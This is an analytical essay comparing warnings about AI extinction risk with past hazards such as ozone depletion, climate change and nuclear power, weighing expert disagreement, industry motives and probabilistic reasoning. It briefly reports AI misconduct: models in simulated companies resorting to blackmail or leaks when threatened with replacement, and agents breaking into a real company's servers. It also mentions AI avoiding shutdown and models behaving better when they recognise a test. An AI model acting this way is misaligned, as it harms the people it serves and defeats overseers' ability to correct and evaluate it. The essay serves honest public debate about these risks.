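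| Novelty | High | High | Low | Low | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Delay before harm | Decades | Decades | Decades | Weeks once one starts | Years | None to decades | Years | Months to decades? |
| Visible culprit | CFC makers | Oil companies? | None | None? | None | Plant operators | Chemical companies | AI companies |
| Everyday benefit | High | High | None | None | High | Indirect | Little for neighbours | Mixed? |
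| Measured mechanism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | For some chemicals | Partly? |
| Expert agreement | Grew with the evidence | High on cause, mixed on severity | High, except on deaths | High on likelihood, low on severity | High, except on deaths | Mixed | Mixed | Low |
| Experts' financial interest | Low | Low? | Low | Some | Some | High | Some | High |
| Available substitutes | Cheap for spray cans | Partial? | Repairs instead | None | Few | Other power sources | Partial | Unclear? |

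Dread, novelty, delayed harm, having someone to blame and everyday benefits mostly affect how much a hazard worries the public. Measurements of the mechanism and agreement among experts have more to do with whether a warning is right. AI can therefore resemble nuclear power in how the public reacts to it and climate change in who raises the alarm, so counting the features it shares with each wouldn't settle which comparison is better.

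AI's entry for dread is high because extinction caused by a machine would be catastrophic, involuntary, uncontrollable and fatal. Even so, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction had not produced sustained public mobilisation. They attribute this to people's reluctance to think about death, their tendency to underestimate exponential growth, and warnings that contain nothing they can relate to themselves.

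Climate change may evoke more dread than its reputation suggests. In April 2020, Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues surveyed 3,203 American internet users about either climate change or the new coronavirus (*Credible Threat*, 2020). Respondents rated both as highly threatening and not very controllable. Dread of the virus was only slightly higher, although it was then killing about 2,000 Americans a day.

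Some people who warn about AI expect a catastrophe within years, and others within decades. Responsibility is easier to assign than for climate change, because a few companies build the most advanced AI systems while almost everyone burns fossil fuels. Experts and the public disagree about the benefits, and a far larger share of AI experts expect to gain personally from AI. Weaker or more specialised systems might substitute for the most advanced ones in many jobs with less risk, but nobody knows how much of the benefit they would preserve.

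### A charismatic threat

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, argue that people tend to worry too much about superintelligence because it is "charismatic". They borrow the word from the sociologist Max Weber, who applied it to people who seem to have superhuman powers. They write that the public likewise cares more about the Siberian tiger than about the endangered sandy blind mole-rat. Their main example of a charismatic threat is Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and their example of an uncharismatic one is climate change.

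Agar and Vilaça distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic reasons for worrying more about a threat. The discovery that a deadly fungus had begun to infect mice would be an intrinsic reason to fear it more, because it is evidence about the fungus. A gripping television series about the same fungus would be an extrinsic reason. They accept that ChatGPT's abilities gave people an intrinsic reason to worry a bit more about AI, but they suspect that films account for part of the increase in worry.

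This distinction is useful, but it can't show that people worry too much about AI. Agar and Vilaça accept that superintelligence is possible and perhaps imminent, but decline to assess how likely it is to turn against people. Without that assessment, we can't tell whether Skynet has made people too worried or brought their concern closer to the right level. Films also dramatise real dangers, as *Contagion* did with a deadly pandemic nine years before COVID-19. Agar and Vilaça also argue that fear of AI leaves less worry for the climate, but studies during the pandemic mostly found that people have limited attention, not a limited capacity for worry.

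In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) sees warnings about AI as the latest in a long series of failed apocalyptic predictions. He cites the novelist H. G. Wells, who expected the end of "everything we call life" soon after the Second World War, and the scholar Hans Morgenthau, who thought in 1979 that nuclear war was inevitable. He also complains that people who see a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade can claim to have been 90 percent right if nothing happens.

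He is correct that survival would hardly test such a forecast. Suppose someone thinks the risk over the decade is equally likely to be 10 percent or 0.1 percent. If humanity survives, the probability that the higher figure was right falls only from 50 percent to:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 47 percent

Mueller's list of failed extinction warnings is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left to list the ones that came true. He also agrees with a newspaper editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If restraint prevented a nuclear war, the warnings were not false alarms, and they support restraining AI. He could answer that such a war was never likely, but his examples don't show that.

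Dread predicts which hazards the public will fear, but it doesn't show that specialists who share the fear are wrong. The belief that people overestimate the danger of nuclear power is based on separate calculations of accidents and deaths. Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* describes a study in which people were more supportive when they saw only the calculated risk and didn't know it referred to nuclear power. Nobody could run the same experiment on advanced AI, because there is no agreed calculation to show people.

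Fear of a new technology can also fade as scientists learn more about it. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* gives artificial sweeteners and silicone breast implants as examples. But according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, AI's newness does not seem to explain why Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists. The center attributes the difference chiefly to a belief that AI research is causing unintended consequences.

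### Specialists who warn first

Alex Steffen, a futurist who writes about the climate, suggests in *Is AI digital coal?* (2026) that the AI crisis is "similar in nature to the climate crisis". In both, he writes, the risks escalate rapidly out of sight, politicians try to deny them, and recognition comes suddenly. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, calls AI and climate change "two civilisation-scale risks". He contrasts forty years of work on the climate, including the IPCC and the Paris Agreement, with a response to AI that he considers barely serious. AI may now lack institutions more than attention. The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026) said in October that AI had "raced to the forefront of the global conversation".

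The comparison works less well for the evidence behind the warnings. Scientists first warned about ozone and the climate before anyone had observed harm, but they based their warnings on measurements of how fast chlorine destroys ozone and how carbon dioxide absorbs heat. They could expect the same laws to hold decades later. *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, a book chapter on uncertainty in world politics, points out that scientists agree climate change is real but still disagree about its speed and amount. It quotes the climate scientist Kate Marvel, who knows exactly which physical laws each air molecule must obey but says "there is no equivalent for human beings".

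AI researchers can only partly predict how their systems will behave. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that language models' errors in predicting text fall smoothly as developers use more data and computing power to train them. Developers can use this pattern to forecast how well a larger model will predict text, but not what it will do when someone gives it a goal and access to other computers.

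Warnings about AI combine observations of existing models with forecasts about future ones. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) discusses both. In June 2025, Anthropic reported tests of 16 models in simulated companies. Under some conditions, such as a threat to replace them, models resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential information. The researchers had deliberately limited the harmless options, so the tests showed that models could behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use. The break-ins of July 2026 are stronger evidence because the agents attacked a real company's servers.

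The forecasts often rely on trends in AI ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. Davila Montenegro accepts that this trend is relevant, but notes that using it to date a catastrophe requires a causal model, which the benchmark doesn't provide.

Such a model would need several steps. Developers would have to build a dangerous system, someone would have to deploy it, the safeguards would have to fail, and people would have to be unable to recover. Suppose each step has a 50 percent chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all four is:

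0.5⁴ ≈ 6 percent

If one cause produces all four steps, the chance could be as high as 50 percent. The same four guesses can therefore give answers that differ eightfold, depending on how closely the steps are linked, which nobody has measured.

Forecasts can be wrong even when the mechanism has been measured, as they were when ozone models didn't include the reactions on polar clouds. A warning without a measured mechanism may still be true, but outsiders have less to check and the remedy is less obvious. Hinton said in 2023 that people could solve climate change if they "just stop burning carbon", but that with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do".

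### Company interests and present harms

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the British science writer Philip Ball calls the extinction warning "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". He argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions most people can't understand, and that journalists therefore defer to them about the dangers. After Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Ball objects less to the probabilities than to the "framing", and he was dismayed that so few reports discussed where such claims came from.

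Other critics say the warnings distract people from harm that is already happening. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, argue that attention to extinction may keep society from dealing with AI's present dangers. Prideaux (2026), in *THE CATASTROPHE WE PREFER TO IMAGINE*, makes the same complaint about climate change. She says people are already losing their homes and lives to it while others are captivated by an imagined apocalypse.

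The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also want less emphasis on extinction, but their argument does not depend on anyone's motives. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control. They recommend making society more resilient to many kinds of failure. O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey supports this view, because the AI researchers in it worried mainly about how people would use the technology. More of these researchers named hype than existential risk as their greatest worry.

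AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that policymakers can give "speculative" risks a low priority. Climate change supports the paper's objection to the second claim, because its harms were still speculative when scientists warned about them in 1979.

AI companies have reasons to encourage both alarm and calm. Alarm may impress investors, because a system that could destroy the world must be very powerful, and strict rules adopted in response can be harder on smaller rivals. But alarm also brings regulation and lawsuits, and it can drive customers away. Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the article calling existential risk an illusion, is a vice president at Google.

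Steffen thinks the climate comparison fails because of these interests, and asks readers to imagine Exxon boasting in 1972 that its oil would melt the ice caps. CFC and fossil fuel companies played down the dangers of their products. Radon-testing companies gained from public concern, but they did not produce the radon.

Ball's account explains the spread of the warning better than its origin. Krueger (2023) points out in *Facing ai extinction* that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, expected machines to take control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger, in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Hinton resigned from Google so he could discuss the risks without considering the effect on the company. People who leave may still own shares or enjoy the attention, but a wish to promote their employer is no longer a likely motive.

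O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone with a political or financial stake in a technology. Such a stake is a good reason to check a person's claim, but it doesn't refute the claim. Davila Montenegro recommends that editors disclose these interests without treating them as proof of insincerity. Even a sincere person with nothing to gain can be mistaken, so motives are weak evidence about the size of the risk.

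The claim that apocalyptic warnings about AI distract from its present harms is easier to test, and the best evidence is against it. In experiments, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed different kinds of AI headlines to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. The University of Zurich reports that people remained concerned about present harms even after reading apocalyptic warnings. But the study measured opinions, so it can't show whether the warnings take up politicians' time or research funding.

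### Experts who disagree

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI were too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters had no similar past events to count and no tested theory for calculating the risk, so they had to rely on personal judgement. A contributor to the online discussion *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus* says it is unclear who the experts on AI risk are, because it isn't an established field like climate science. The contributor adds that researchers who build AI systems know how to make progress on particular problems, but this doesn't necessarily make them good at forecasting the effects on the world.

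Experts disagree about whether AI poses an existential risk. When The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* asked five experts, three said no. Even Hinton's own figures differ widely. The Conversation cites his estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction within three decades. *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts his "independent personal assessment" at more than 50 percent. He may have lowered the first figure to allow for colleagues who are less worried.

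*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, while others saw it as an agent that might escape control. Even so, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, but worried people may also read more about them.

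On their companion page, Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of consensus a sign of an immature field. Krueger, an AI researcher, thinks many of his colleagues dismissed the danger for cultural and historical reasons. Before neural networks began to succeed in 2012, he did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime either.

Climate scientists once disagreed about whether people were causing the warming, and scientists in different fields have disagreed about nuclear power, so disagreement does not clearly set AI apart from these hazards. AI is unusual in that researchers have not agreed on which measurements would settle the dispute. If the field is immature, experts could eventually agree that the danger is real or that it is small.

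### How little the direction of a gap proves

A made-up example shows how much someone should learn from the fact that experts are more alarmed than the public. Call a hazard "real" if it would cause serious harm without preventive action. Suppose 10 percent of possible hazards are real, and experts are more alarmed than the public about 80 percent of the real ones and 20 percent of the unreal ones. Out of 1,000 hazards, that means alarm about 80 of the 100 real ones and 180 of the 900 others. The chance that a hazard is real, given the experts' alarm, is:

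80 ÷ (80 + 180) ≈ 31 percent

If experts are instead alarmed about 40 percent of the unreal hazards, the chance is:

80 ÷ (80 + 360) ≈ 18 percent

In both cases, the alarm makes the hazard more likely to be real, but it is still probably not real. The two probabilities also depend heavily on the starting figure, and fall to about 4 and 2 percent if only 1 percent of possible hazards are real. Any of these probabilities could still justify expensive precautions if the harm were extinction.

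With the first set of numbers, experts are not more alarmed than the public about 20 real hazards and 720 unreal ones, so a hazard in this group has about a 3 percent chance of being real. Whether experts are more or less alarmed than the public about AI depends on which experts one asks, so neither the 31 percent nor the 3 percent figure clearly applies.

Nobody knows how often experts raise the alarm about real hazards or about harmless things. Histories preserve an unrepresentative selection of warnings, and calculating the rate of false alarms would also require counting all the harmless things that never worried experts. Researchers would have to agree on who counts as an expert and how much worry counts as alarm. Even a reliable rate for chemicals and viruses might not apply to AI, whose own makers are among those raising the alarm.

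### Evidence about AI itself

The comparison with nuclear power would be more convincing if specialists with no stake in AI became less worried as they learned more, and if advanced systems built up a long record with few serious failures. Evidence that public fear follows films and headlines more closely than test results would also strengthen the comparison.

The comparison with climate change would be stronger if independent teams measured the same dangerous tendency, found that it grew in a regular way as models became more capable, and correctly predicted it in models not yet built. Growing agreement among researchers who began as sceptics would also support the comparison, as would company documents that showed more concern in private than in public, as Exxon's did about warming.

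Direct evidence could make both comparisons unnecessary. The most useful evidence would show how often AI systems act against their instructions in realistic conditions, whether safeguards still work when a system tries to get around them, and whether researchers can identify a model's goals from its internal workings. Whether a system could keep itself running without human help also matters. The physicist Davila Montenegro notes that AI depends on processors, electricity and cooling. This dependence limits what AI can do but doesn't make it safe, because a harmful system could use existing equipment.

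Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. If 10,000 realistic trials produce no serious failure, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, since even at that rate there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing none:

(1 − 0.0003)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A service that handled 100 million similar tasks a day could then have 30,000 serious failures daily. The trials would also be less informative if a model could recognise a test and behave better during it.

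No experiment can safely test a forecast of extinction, but researchers can check forecasts of the steps before it. Davila Montenegro asks forecasters to state their assumptions and the observations that would change their minds. Someone who expects a catastrophe by 2036 should be able to say what AI systems will be doing by 2028 if the forecast is right, and so should someone who expects AI to remain a normal technology.
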